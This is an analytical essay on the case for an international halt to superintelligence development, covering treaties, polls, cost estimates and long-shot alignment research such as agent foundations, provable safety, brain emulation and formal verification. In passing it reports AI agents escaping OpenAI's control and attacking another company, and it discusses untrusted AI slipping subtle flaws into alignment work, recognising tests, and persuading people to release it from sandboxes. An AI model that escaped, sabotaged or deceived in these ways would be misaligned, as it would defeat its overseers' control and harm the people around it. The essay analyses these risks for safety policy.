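Many prominent people have asked for a pause. In October 2025, according to The Daily Beast's *'Godfathers of AI' Warn Superintelligence Could Trigger Human Extinction*, more than 2,000 people signed a call to ban the development of superintelligence, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon. The number of signatories grew to tens of thousands within weeks. The ban would last until there is scientific consensus that superintelligence can be safe and strong public support for building it. Signing was not a binding commitment, but few other causes have the support of both Bengio and Bannon.

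*Pacing the Frontier*, a statement signed by 1,171 employees of the leading AI companies, asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately controlling the pace of automated AI research. The signatories include Amodei of Anthropic and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. The statement doesn't ask for a slowdown now, and no signatory promises one. Anthropic had written in June that it would be good for the world to have the option to slow or pause. In December, Mowshowitz (2026) noted in *AI #197* that Amodei had followed this with a five-part plan for legislation and a list of steps Anthropic had taken on its own.

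In an AP-NORC poll published in October 2026, 64% of American adults said AI was developing too fast and 8% said too slowly. In a September Quinnipiac poll, 73% said they were somewhat or very concerned that AI could threaten human survival. These figures would help a politician who wanted a treaty, but they don't show that voters would accept its drawbacks, or that they care about it as much as they do about prices or health care.

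OpenAI has shown that a company can pause briefly. Axios reported that in August 2026 it announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning (training by reward). Fortune (2026) reported that on 28 August, ten days after the announcement, OpenAI began training a model significantly more powerful than any it had released. It paused again from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI says it now trains its most advanced models without live internet access and can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. OpenAI used the pauses to investigate incidents and repair safeguards. They put no obligation on its competitors, or on OpenAI itself afterwards.

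The talks between the United States and China matter more, since MIRI's plan depends on those two countries. In September 2026 the American government announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. After the two presidents met in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. In its account, China said AI should always be under human control. According to Voice of America, the US Treasury Secretary said the leaders had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions, but neither side put this in a written statement. The two countries now have a way to talk about AI in an emergency, which they would need for a treaty, but neither has agreed to limit training.

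The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on 30 November for countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. His office said Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial use. So far the compact is a proposal that no other country has to accept, and its four subjects do not include a limit on how capable AI may become.

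In April 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders, who wants a treaty, said the Senate had not seriously discussed the threat. Even some people who want an international deal would let development continue. Axios' *First look* (2026) described a July report that recommends a verified US–China slowdown, with companies in several countries moving towards superintelligence over perhaps a decade.

On this evidence, a few percent seems a fair estimate of h for the next few years. To justify a figure above 10%, someone would need to explain which government is going to propose the treaty and why the other would sign. In the incidents of summer 2026, AI agents escaped OpenAI's control and attacked another company. Many people had expected warnings of this kind to change politics, but these led to pauses of days or weeks. Still, governments can change course very quickly when frightened. In January 2020, hardly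 anyone expected much of the world to be under lockdown by April.

### What earlier bans achieved

Attempts to control nuclear weapons, nuclear power, chemical weapons and the editing of human embryos have had mixed results. Malo Bourgon, MIRI's chief executive, was a guest on an episode of the podcast Clearer Thinking about the lessons of these technologies.

| Restraint | How countries checked compliance | What happened |
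|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | Inspections, mostly of declared sites | Nine countries have the weapons; Iraq hid a programme while a member, and North Korea left and built a bomb |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | No inspections | The Soviet Union secretly employed tens of thousands of people on such weapons |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, 1972 | Mainly satellites | Both superpowers largely complied for 30 years, until the US withdrew |
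| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 | Declarations and inspections | Members had destroyed all declared stockpiles by 2023; Syria used chemical weapons after joining |
| National rules against births from edited embryos | National regulators | A Chinese scientist announced the first such births in 2018 and went to prison |

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty did better than many people expected. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that there might be 15 to 25 nuclear powers by the 1970s. The treaty slowed the spread of nuclear weapons but didn't stop it, and North Korea still built them. If MIRI is right about superintelligence, one country building it in defiance of a treaty would be enough to kill everyone.

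AI training, like nuclear weapons work, needs large, expensive facilities that are hard to hide, but AI research is more like biology, where a small team in an ordinary building can make progress unseen. The Soviet biological weapons programme shows that a country can secretly break a ban on such work when there are no inspections. This may make the research ban the weakest part of MIRI's plan.

The missile treaty is the most encouraging case, because two enemies gave up a weapon they both wanted for fear of where the race would lead. Its thirty years would also be long enough for the 20-year halt in the earlier example. But none of the treaties in the table stopped a technology with anything like AI's commercial value, though nuclear power comes closer. Several rich countries abandoned it or stopped expanding it after accidents and rising costs, while others kept building reactors. A halt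 to AI would have to include those other countries too.

### Cheating and catching up

Sanctions and sabotage might work against a small country, but it is harder to see who would enforce a halt against the United States or China. Scher and colleagues rely on both governments coming to believe that superintelligence would kill their own people too, so neither would want to build it. That is reasonable if both do believe it. But if one thinks the risk is 10% and the prize is world domination, it might cheat, and the other, suspecting this, might cheat first. The inspections are meant to prevent that by letting each side see what the other is doing.

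A secret project would need thousands of chips, a lot of electricity and some of the few people who know how to use them. Any of these could expose it, but if algorithms keep improving, the project could be smaller and harder to detect. Scher and colleagues admit that leaders might have to weigh the risk of a hidden project against the risk of abandoning the agreement and building superintelligence themselves. Even a project that escaped detection would probably be slower than today's open race, so an imperfect halt could still delay superintelligence by some years.

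A halt that is too narrow has a different problem, which is that those outside it catch up. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If only the United States and China stopped, the next country would take perhaps a couple of years. Decker (2026), in *Three Points About AI Safety*, raises the same objection to companies stopping on their own. He argues that safety takes money and time, which only a company with a comfortable lead can spare, so a pause by the leaders would leave all the companies about level and taking more risks. (A company called Mechanize sponsored the post, though he says his views are independent.) This is a good argument against an unconditional pause by the most careful companies, but it doesn't apply to a halt that binds everyone.

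In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, the safety researcher Irving (2026) defends a version that avoids most of this drawback. One company announces that it has stopped its capability research, moves those staff to alignment and products, and resumes the research if no other company follows. For a company six months ahead, a one-month trial would use up a sixth of its lead. Irving also doubts that companies would be any easier to persuade if they only had to promise to pause when others do. A company would have to judge from ambiguous evidence whether its rivals had stopped, and companies seldom act on such evidence.

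A halt could also end in a rush. If factories kept making chips and researchers kept having ideas, the first company to resume could make several years' progress in a few months. MIRI's draft treaty would reduce this risk by tracking chips and restricting research. Governments strong enough to impose a halt could also make companies resume slowly, though they might not if the halt ended because the treaty had collapsed.

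### What a halt would cost

About 60 million people die each year, and a superintelligence that worked as intended might prevent most of those deaths. Suppose, generously, that it would prevent all of them at once. Someone who puts b, the chance of success without a halt, at 60% expects 4.8 billion of the people now alive to benefit. If they put a, the chance of success with a halt, at 80%, they should expect a halt of less than about 33 years to benefit more of the people now alive, even though some would die waiting. For someone who puts a at 50% and b at 2%, the limit is over a century. So a short or medium halt passes this test even for a fairly optimistic person, while a 50-year halt passes only for pessimists.

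A halt might also never end. wolajacy (2026) argues in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* that recent progress depends on enormous investment that would be hard to restart, so a pause would probably bring on an AI winter, a long period of little funding. On this view, never building superintelligence is worse than even a moderate risk of extinction. Katja Grace, who runs the AI Impacts surveys, finds the fear of a permanent halt hard to understand, and in *Live disagreements with people around me* (2026) compares it to someone on fire who doesn't want the flames put out in case they can never get warm again. If superintelligence is as valuable as its supporters think, people are unlikely to forget about it.

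Grace seems right about this, since AI has recovered from two winters. MIRI itself says that never building superintelligence would be a tragedy. But even a halt that was certain to be permanent would be better than a 2% chance of surviving superintelligence, unless a future without superintelligence is worth less than 2% as much as one with it. For someone who puts b at 60%, the future without it would have to be worth at least 60% as much for a halt to be the better choice. So wolajacy's argument can be sound at moderate risk and still give a pessimist no reason to oppose a halt.

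Governments could also misuse the powers that a halt would give them, such as tracking researchers and inspecting computers. Scher and colleagues accept this, but think that whoever controlled an aligned superintelligence could have far more power over everyone else. The comparison is persuasive if superintelligence is coming soon. If it is decades away, a halt would impose surveillance now for protection that people might not need for a long time.

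### Harm in worlds where alignment is tractable

Someone who thinks b is almost zero has little to lose by attacking every plan except a halt, but other people may lose a lot. The blogger Scott Alexander supports a global pause, which he calls Plan A, but wants to keep Plan C as a fallback. In Plan C, the companies that take alignment seriously stay ahead of the others, then stop on the brink of superintelligence and spend their lead on alignment research. In *Against SURA*, Alexander (2026) criticises people who would give up this fallback for a tiny increase in the chance of a pause. SURA stands for "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness", the idea that careful companies should stop and their worried employees should quit even if the race goes on without them.

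The formula shows how large a fall in b would cancel the benefit of raising h. Suppose h is 5%, and a campaign raises it to 6% but also lowers b, because careful people leave the companies where they were doing some good. On the pessimist's figures, with a at 50% and b at 2%, the campaign helps unless b falls by more than half a point, a quarter of its value. On the optimist's figures, with a at 80% and b at 60%, it does harm if b falls by more than about 0.2 points, less than a two-hundredth of its value. Someone who gives the pessimist's figures a 90% chance of being right and the optimist's 10% should oppose the campaign if it would cut b by more than about 6% of its value. Most of the expected harm comes from the optimist's case, even though this person considers it unlikely, because b is much higher there and the same percentage cut removes more.

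The fallback may do harm too. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, thinks it amounts to racing. In *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), he points out that both Alexander and openly nationalistic technologists want the good side to build powerful AI first so that the bad side doesn't. If this kind of reasoning makes rivals race harder, Plan C lowers h. On the pessimist's figures, a fallback that raised b by one point would do net harm if it lowered h by more than about two points. On the optimist's figures, it would have to lower h by nearly five points, almost all of h, to do net harm.

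Zvi Mowshowitz thinks that people need a very good reason to keep building something that might kill everyone. In *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, Mowshowitz (2026) also argues that quitting in public obviously works to raise the alarm, though he finds that he and Alexander differ less in practice than it first appears. Nobody has measured how much a resignation changes either h or b. Still, Alexander's objection applies much more to quitting than to asking for a treaty, because a senator who proposes talks with China doesn't take a safety researcher away from Anthropic.

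### Short delays and preparations for a later halt

A halt that falls far short of MIRI's plan could still be valuable. If there is a 95% chance that AI is about to kill everyone, a six-month delay gives eight billion people about 3.8 billion more years of life in expectation. If survivors live 40 more years each, as assumed earlier, raising the chance of survival by one percentage point gives the same people 3.2 billion years. So someone who counts only people now alive should value the delay slightly more than the extra percentage point, even if the delay does nothing to improve the chance of survival. Someone who cares mostly about future generations would value the delay far less unless it raised that chance.

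Tools for monitoring chips could be worth more than a short delay. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a future disaster makes the great powers want a halt. If they don't know where the chips are, they might have a 10% chance of imposing it in time, which makes h 3%. If they already have a register of chips and trained inspectors, that chance might be 50%, which makes h 15%. The 12-point increase in h would raise the chance of survival by almost six points on the pessimist's figures and by 2.4 points on the optimist's. The register would be worth nothing if the first disaster left no survivors, or if governments never became frightened enough to use it.

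MIRI says that nothing less than a worldwide shutdown will prevent disaster, but it accepts partial steps towards one. Scher and colleagues describe a staged route that begins with transparency and confidence-building between governments, and the signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* want governments to develop some of the same tools. These early steps probably have the widest support of any part of the programme, since they don't require anyone to agree on p(doom) or to stop anything yet. Governments would need to start soon, because companies keep buying chips, and the more unregistered chips there are, the harder it will be to find them all.

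## Long-shot technical research

The value of a halt depends largely on what researchers achieve in the extra years. Some programmes could use several decades well but would probably achieve little in five years. Four often-discussed examples are a mathematical theory of agency, AI with provable safety guarantees, the enhancement of human intelligence, and whole brain emulation (running a working copy of a brain on a computer). All four are long shots, meaning they will probably fail but would greatly change the outcome if they worked.

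In 2022 Bensinger wrote that MIRI hoped to see more work that seemed unlikely to succeed but, if it did, would help a lot in the future MIRI thought most likely. He thought nearly everyone in the field was instead pursuing ideas with better prospects that could help only if alignment turned out easier than MIRI expected. Long-shot research can have poor odds, but it shouldn't depend on a convenient assumption about the world, since people who make one such assumption tend to make more. Bensinger also thought nobody could tell in advance which directions would work, so he wanted hundreds of people to try hundreds of approaches and much of the field to move later to whichever did best.

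### Works, in time, adopted

A research programme has to do three things to affect survival. It has to succeed, it has to succeed before somebody builds a dangerous superintelligence, and the people building AI have to use the result. So

chance of mattering = P(works) × P(in time) × P(adopted),

where each probability assumes that the earlier conditions hold. A programme with a 20% chance of working, a 10% chance of being in time and a 30% chance of adoption has a 0.6% chance of mattering. If a halt raised the second factor to 80%, the chance would be 4.8%.

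Halts and slow research therefore reinforce each other. Doubling the chance that the research works, from 20% to 40%, adds 0.6 percentage points without a halt and 4.8 points with one. Research also makes a halt more useful, because a halt that ends with alignment no better understood only delays the danger.

A research programme with a 0.6% chance of success can be well worth funding. If success would raise humanity's chance of survival from 2% to 50%, the programme adds about 0.29 percentage points to that chance, or 23 million lives in expectation. A funder should count only the difference their own money makes, which is smaller. If a billion dollars raised the chance of the research working from 19% to 20%, it would add about 0.014 percentage points to the chance of survival. That is still nearly 30 times the increase safety work needs to match bed nets when catastrophe within five years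 is 95% likely.

The formula also leaves out partial success. A tool from a failed programme might help another programme, and a proof that some approach can't work might help persuade a government to stop.

### A mathematical theory of agency

Researchers in agent foundations try to work out what it means for any sufficiently capable mind to have goals, beliefs and concepts, whatever the mind is made of. Much of MIRI's technical research was in this field, and some of its researchers were still working on it in 2022.

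*The Plan − 2025 Update* (Wentworth, 2025) sets out one route from theory to safety. Researchers would first learn how minds form abstractions, the simplified summaries they use to think about a complicated world. With that theory, they could reliably read an AI's internal concepts, even in untested situations. They would then look among those concepts for a good goal and redirect the part of the AI that searches for plans so that it pursues that goal.

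The plan depends on different minds finding the same abstractions useful. Wentworth's example is a gas in a box. The molecules collide chaotically, so any small uncertainty about their positions soon grows until the details are useless for prediction. Only a few quantities remain useful, such as the total energy, the number of molecules and the volume, so a human, an alien and a superintelligence would all have to describe the gas in those terms.

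His main result so far is a mathematical account of such summaries, which he calls natural latents. In the simplest case, a system has two parts, X₁ and X₂. A summary Λ is a natural latent if it meets two conditions:

- X₁ and X₂ are independent once Λ is known, so Λ accounts for everything the parts have in common.
- Λ can be worked out from X₁ alone, and also from X₂ alone.

The temperature of the gas roughly meets both conditions for two distant regions of the box. But the theory explains much less about how a mind would represent such a summary, or what laws would connect one summary to another. Wentworth spent 2025 looking for the next step and doesn't know what it will look like.

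His published estimates suggest the work will be slow. In 2024 he and a colleague thought they needed to be three or four times as productive to be on track. If they had about ten years in mind, as one reader inferred, the work would take 30 or 40 years at their present speed. This kind of work is often funded one researcher at a time. *Understanding Trust Project Update* reports that one theorist had grants and donations for 2025 and 2026 and was asking for money for 2027.

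Critics say the programme jumps from toy examples to a general theory. One commenter compared looking for a formula for good concepts to looking for one for a strong economy, which depends on many separate ideas. *Agent foundations* defends the field's lack of experiments by arguing that its subject doesn't depend on any particular material, but concedes that researchers are still working out which mathematical objects to study.

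A more damaging objection is that a mind may have no separate goal to redirect. The same commenter thinks a mind's values are spread messily through the whole mind, so replacing them would be about as hard as writing a new one. Even a complete theory of abstraction wouldn't solve that. Another commenter replied that people can easily plan for goals they don't have, which suggests planning and goals are partly separate. That seems true over an hour or two, but a superintelligence would have to keep its new goal while it learned and rebuilt itself for as long as it existed.

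### AI with provable safety guarantees

A second group hopes to avoid having to trust AI. People would write a mathematical model of the part of the world an AI can affect, and a specification of which outcomes are acceptable. The AI would propose a plan or a controller, together with a proof that it meets the specification. A small, simple program called the gatekeeper would check the proof and block anything that failed. Even a brilliant, hostile AI could not get a false proof past it. For this to protect everyone, governments and companies would have to agree to deploy powerful AI only through gatekeepers.

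The largest test of the idea is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of ARIA, the British government's agency for ambitious research. It began in 2024 under David Dalrymple, known as davidad, and is due to end in late 2027. Dalrymple had planned to fund a team to train specialised AI for the work. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), he explains that he cancelled this because general models were improving so fast that they would probably acquire the same skills. ARIA moved the £18 million meant for the team to tools for writing and checking proofs.

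The other change is that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, according to Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis from May 2026. Under Ammann, who replaced Dalrymple as director, the programme now concentrates on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. ARIA's programme page, also titled *Safeguarded AI*, adds that events had falsified the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not be made openly available. Progress in AI thus raised one of the three factors, the chance that the tools would work, but lowered another, the chance that anyone would adopt them as a condition of deployment. Better defences against hackers are still useful, but they are a much smaller goal than keeping every powerful AI behind a gatekeeper.

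The hardest part of the original plan is writing the specification. A proof guarantees only that a plan is acceptable according to the model and the specification, and a superintelligence would be very good at finding harmful plans that satisfy both. Ammann accepts that as AI takes over the search for proofs, trust in the results depends on the specifications and assumptions, which people must still understand and audit. That may be manageable for an electricity grid, but nobody knows how to write an equivalent specification for keeping humanity in control of its future.

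### Enhancing human intelligence

Yudkowsky and Soares have suggested that humanity use a halt in AI development to make some people much more intelligent. Those people could then solve alignment, or at least recognise when a proposed solution was wrong. An enhanced person would start with ordinary human emotions and upbringing, so trusting their values would be less risky than trusting those of a new kind of mind.

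The best understood method of raising intelligence is to choose among embryos by their genes. The geneticist Shai Carmi and colleagues calculated in 2019 that, with the genetic data then available, this would add about 2.5 IQ points on average. Better data should increase the gain, but a very large gain would require editing many genes at once or selecting over several generations of cells in a laboratory. Nobody has done either in people. National bans on births from edited embryos would also have to change.

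Two companies working on technologies related to human intelligence enhancement raised money from investors in 2025, though neither has made anyone more intelligent. Preventive, an American company, raised about $30 million to study embryo editing for preventing disease. Neuralink, which makes brain implants that let paralysed people control computers, raised $650 million.

The decisive objection to enhancing human intelligence is that it would take too long. A child conceived in 2027 would be 25 in 2052, and researchers would first need years to make a large enhancement safe. Anyone who expects superintelligence within a decade would therefore have to count on a long halt in AI development or hope for a treatment that works on adults, whose brains are far harder to alter. The enhanced people also might not work on safety. Without a halt, some would probably join AI companies and speed up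 AI development.

### Whole brain emulation

An emulation is a computer model that reproduces the internal workings of a particular kind of brain, whereas a language model reproduces only some of what people write. Emulations could help in two ways. If the first very powerful digital minds were emulated people, they would have human values from the start. Alternatively, an emulation of a trusted alignment researcher could be copied many times and, with enough hardware, run faster than a living researcher.

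To emulate a brain on a computer, scientists would have to record how neurons fire, map the connections between them, and fit a digital model to both sets of data. Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* describes the progress on each step. Researchers have mapped every connection in the brain of a fruit fly, which has about 140,000 neurons, and a 2024 model built on that map reproduced the activity behind feeding and grooming. The cost of mapping has fallen from about $16,500 per neuron in the first worm mapped to about $100 in recent small animals. A Chinese team has simulated 86 billion neurons, the number in a human brain, but had to guess most of the connections and ran the model at 1/120 of real speed.

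Recording neural activity is much further behind. According to the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025), no method has yet captured every spike from every neuron in any organism's brain. Schons says the most anyone has recorded is about half of a tiny worm's neurons for a few minutes.

Schons thinks an accurate emulation of an insect-sized brain could arrive in three to eight years with about $100 million of investment. If that succeeds, he expects a mouse brain emulation in the 2030s for about $1 billion and a human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions, though the human date could slip by 20 to 50 years. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* also puts human brain simulation a few decades away. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates current spending at only the low tens of millions of dollars a year, with fewer than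 500 people working on the problem.

That memo argues that brain emulation will come too late to help. Its writer expects human-level AI within 20 years and probably within ten. Even with superintelligent AI doing the research, emulation would take at least six months and more likely over a year, because the tissue has to be fixed, stained and scanned, and scientists would want to test the process on mice before destroying a human brain. Schons began by hoping to make AI safer, but is now less certain that emulation would do so because AI is advancing so quickly.

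An early emulation might also be a poor researcher. Most current models leave out the changes in connections between neurons that let a brain learn, so they could behave plausibly for seconds or minutes but couldn't form memories. According to the memo, if scientists got the rules of learning slightly wrong, the result might resemble someone on long-term medication, recognisable but with altered emotions and personality. That would weaken the main reason for trusting an emulation. Each emulation would need roughly 20,000 advanced AI chips, so 1% of the world's projected supply at the end of 2027 would run about 50.

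### What a long halt would change

The figures below are rough guesses for the three factors, assuming a 30-year halt. They are meant only to illustrate how differently a halt would affect the four programmes.

| Programme | Works | In time without a halt | Adopted | Matters without a halt | In time with a halt | Matters with a halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theory of agency | 10% | 10% | 50% | 0.5% | 60% | 3.0% |
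| Provable guarantees | 20% | 20% | 10% | 0.4% | 80% | 1.6% |
| Intelligence enhancement | 30% | 1% | 50% | 0.15% | 50% | 7.5% |
| Whole brain emulation | 20% | 1% | 50% | 0.1% | 40% | 4.0% |

On these guesses, a theory of agency is the best of the four if there is no halt, and intelligence enhancement is the best if there is one. Enhancement becomes better than theory when the chance of a 30-year halt exceeds about 7%. That chance would be hard to reach, since even a treaty with a 2% chance of collapsing each year would last 30 years only 55% of the time.

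A shorter slowdown would favor theory and proofs. Rodriguez and Cox (2026) interviewed Daniel Kokotajlo, whose group wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, about his proposal for roughly a decade of slower, more open development. A theory might mature in ten years, but children conceived at the start would still be too young to do research.

### Having AI do the alignment research

The leading laboratories plan instead to use AI systems to do much of the alignment research. OpenAI made this an explicit goal in July 2023, when it promised a fifth of the computing power it had then secured to building a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher within four years. It disbanded the team in May 2024, and Jan Leike, one of the team's leaders, moved to Anthropic to pursue the same idea.

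Karnofsky's "success without dignity" relied on much the same idea, that AI could do far more safety research than people can. Thousands of copies working day and night might do more in a month than the whole human field does in a year. People would need to make a system of about human ability trustworthy enough to help align a slightly better one, which would help align the next, instead of aligning a superintelligence themselves. Supporters also think that checking research is usually easier than doing it, much as a reader can follow a proof they couldn't have found.

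The plan does very well on two of the three factors. Automated research becomes possible at about the time it becomes necessary, and the companies that would have to adopt the results are the ones producing them. If both factors are 90%, someone who thinks the plan is 60% likely to work should give it a 49% chance of mattering. A pessimist who thinks it is 1% likely to work should still give it a 0.8% chance, slightly more than the 0.6% in the first example.

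Pessimists reply that the companies would already have to trust the AI doing the research. An AI with other goals could produce plausible work with a subtle flaw, or do its best on everything except the part that would constrain it. An AI that wasn't hostile could also produce flawed work, because rewarding research that impresses human judges trains the AI to impress them, whether or not the research is right. Wentworth expects to hand some work to AI if time is short, but thinks human understanding will remain the bottleneck, because people need it to tell real progress from what he calls slop.

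Errors can also accumulate as one generation of AI hands the work to the next. If each of ten handovers had a 95% chance of preserving the right goals, and nobody caught the failures, all ten would succeed about 60% of the time. Supporters answer that people and other AIs would catch some failures. That depends on the failures being visible, and the newest models often recognise when someone is testing them.

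One commenter on Wentworth's plan considered asking an AI to produce emulated people, who could then arrange a ban on further AI. But an AI able to do a century of brain research in a month could probably also make years of progress on AI algorithms in a day, so it might be both capable enough to help and weak enough to control for only days.

This reply is strongest for work whose quality nobody can measure, such as a new theory of what it means for an AI to share human goals, and much weaker for work that an experiment or a proof checker can verify. A company could give an untrusted AI the verifiable work and keep the rest for people, but if MIRI is right about alignment, most of the difficulty is in the work left to people.

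### Whether AI shortens the long shots

In 2026 AI began solving problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. In October OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem about the limits of efficient computation. Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026) reports that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof contains a completely new construction. In November an AI system proved another conjecture, which Aaronson had helped pose, on the third day of a run. The Riemann hypothesis, open since 1859, was proved using AI the same month.

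These results make it hard to argue that AI can only rearrange known ideas, and they are good news for any research programme that only has proofs left to do. But in each case people had already stated exactly what they wanted proved, and agent foundations mostly hasn't reached that stage. One of Wentworth's open questions is why so many technical diagrams, from electrical circuits to charts of dependencies, have the same basic form. He would like a proof that this form is fully general, but someone first has to decide how to state the theorem.

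If 30% of a 40-year programme consisted of proving well-stated theorems, and AI made that part a hundred times faster, the programme would still take about 28 years. It would take about 14 if AI also doubled the speed of everything else. These gains would raise the chance of finishing in time only if the same AI sped up progress towards superintelligence by a smaller factor than it sped up the programme.

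MIRI's draft treaty would halt the training of stronger models but let companies keep using existing ones, so theorists might have years of help from today's mathematical systems. This is probably the best new argument for combining a halt with theoretical research. AI would help human enhancement less, because children would grow up no faster. Schons also doubts that AI will greatly speed up brain emulation, because the slowest steps involve handling physical tissue.

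Progress on software has been just as quick. Verified software comes with a proof that a checking program has confirmed. People once needed about 20 person-years to verify a single operating system kernel, seL4. In May, *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (Yao, 2026) said that cost still kept verification out of most real products. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), published in October, describes how Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries in a project with the company Theorem. In some cases Claude first had to fix bugs, a few of which had gone unnoticed for years.

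Keles (2026) notes in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* that Claude wrote a billion lines of proof code for the project. That is too much for anyone to read, but people don't have to trust Claude's work because a much smaller program checks every step. This is close to the division of labour ARIA hoped its programme would produce, in which a powerful AI searches for proofs and a simple program checks them, and it arrived before the programme was due to end.

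### Proofs about software and proofs about neural networks

It is often easy to state what ordinary software should never do. One property in Anthropic's project is that certain test programs can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. Each instruction in such a program has a precise meaning, and a proof can work through the program piece by piece.

Even here, people have to choose the right property. In *What TLA+ can and can't check*, Wayne (2026) warns against the excitement about TLA+, a language for describing how systems change over time. It can express a rule such as "at most one traffic light is ever green", but someone has to think of the rule, and some properties can't be expressed in it at all. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), writing from a company that sells verification, make a similar point in *The proof is in the spec*. They argue that as AI makes proofs easier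 to produce, the hard part becomes choosing the specification and the model.

A neural network is also a program, and every multiplication in it is exactly defined. But the behaviour people care about comes from billions of numbers that training has adjusted, and no known part of the network corresponds to "tells the truth" or "accepts being switched off". Researchers can prove narrow facts about small networks, for example that changing a few pixels won't alter how one classifies a particular picture. They can't yet prove that a network "does not deceive its operators", even with a faster theorem prover, because they can't state that property as a condition on the numbers.

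What the network does also depends on the world around it. Ammann acknowledges that a direct proof that a neural network keeps a power grid stable may be out of reach. Her programme's alternative is to find a certificate, a mathematical object that is hard to discover but easy to check. The classic example is a Lyapunov function, which works like the height of a ball in a bowl. If some quantity V falls at every step until the grid reaches its safe state,

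V(next state) < V(current state),

then the grid must settle, however complicated the network controlling it is. AI can search for V, and a simple program can check it.

This works because engineers can describe the grid and its safe state fairly well. A superintelligence would act in a world of people, companies and governments, which nobody can model nearly as accurately, and the definition of "safe" would have to cover harms nobody has thought of. Getting from 123 libraries to a proof about such a system would take new ideas about what to prove, which neither the mathematical results of 2026 nor Anthropic's project provides.

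Proofs about ordinary software could still help with AI indirectly. Companies run models inside software that controls which files and networks the models can reach, and OpenAI's summer incidents show how much depends on that software. Verified code could close many of the holes an AI might use to escape. That would make it safer to use an untrusted system for research, at least until it became capable enough to persuade someone to let it out.
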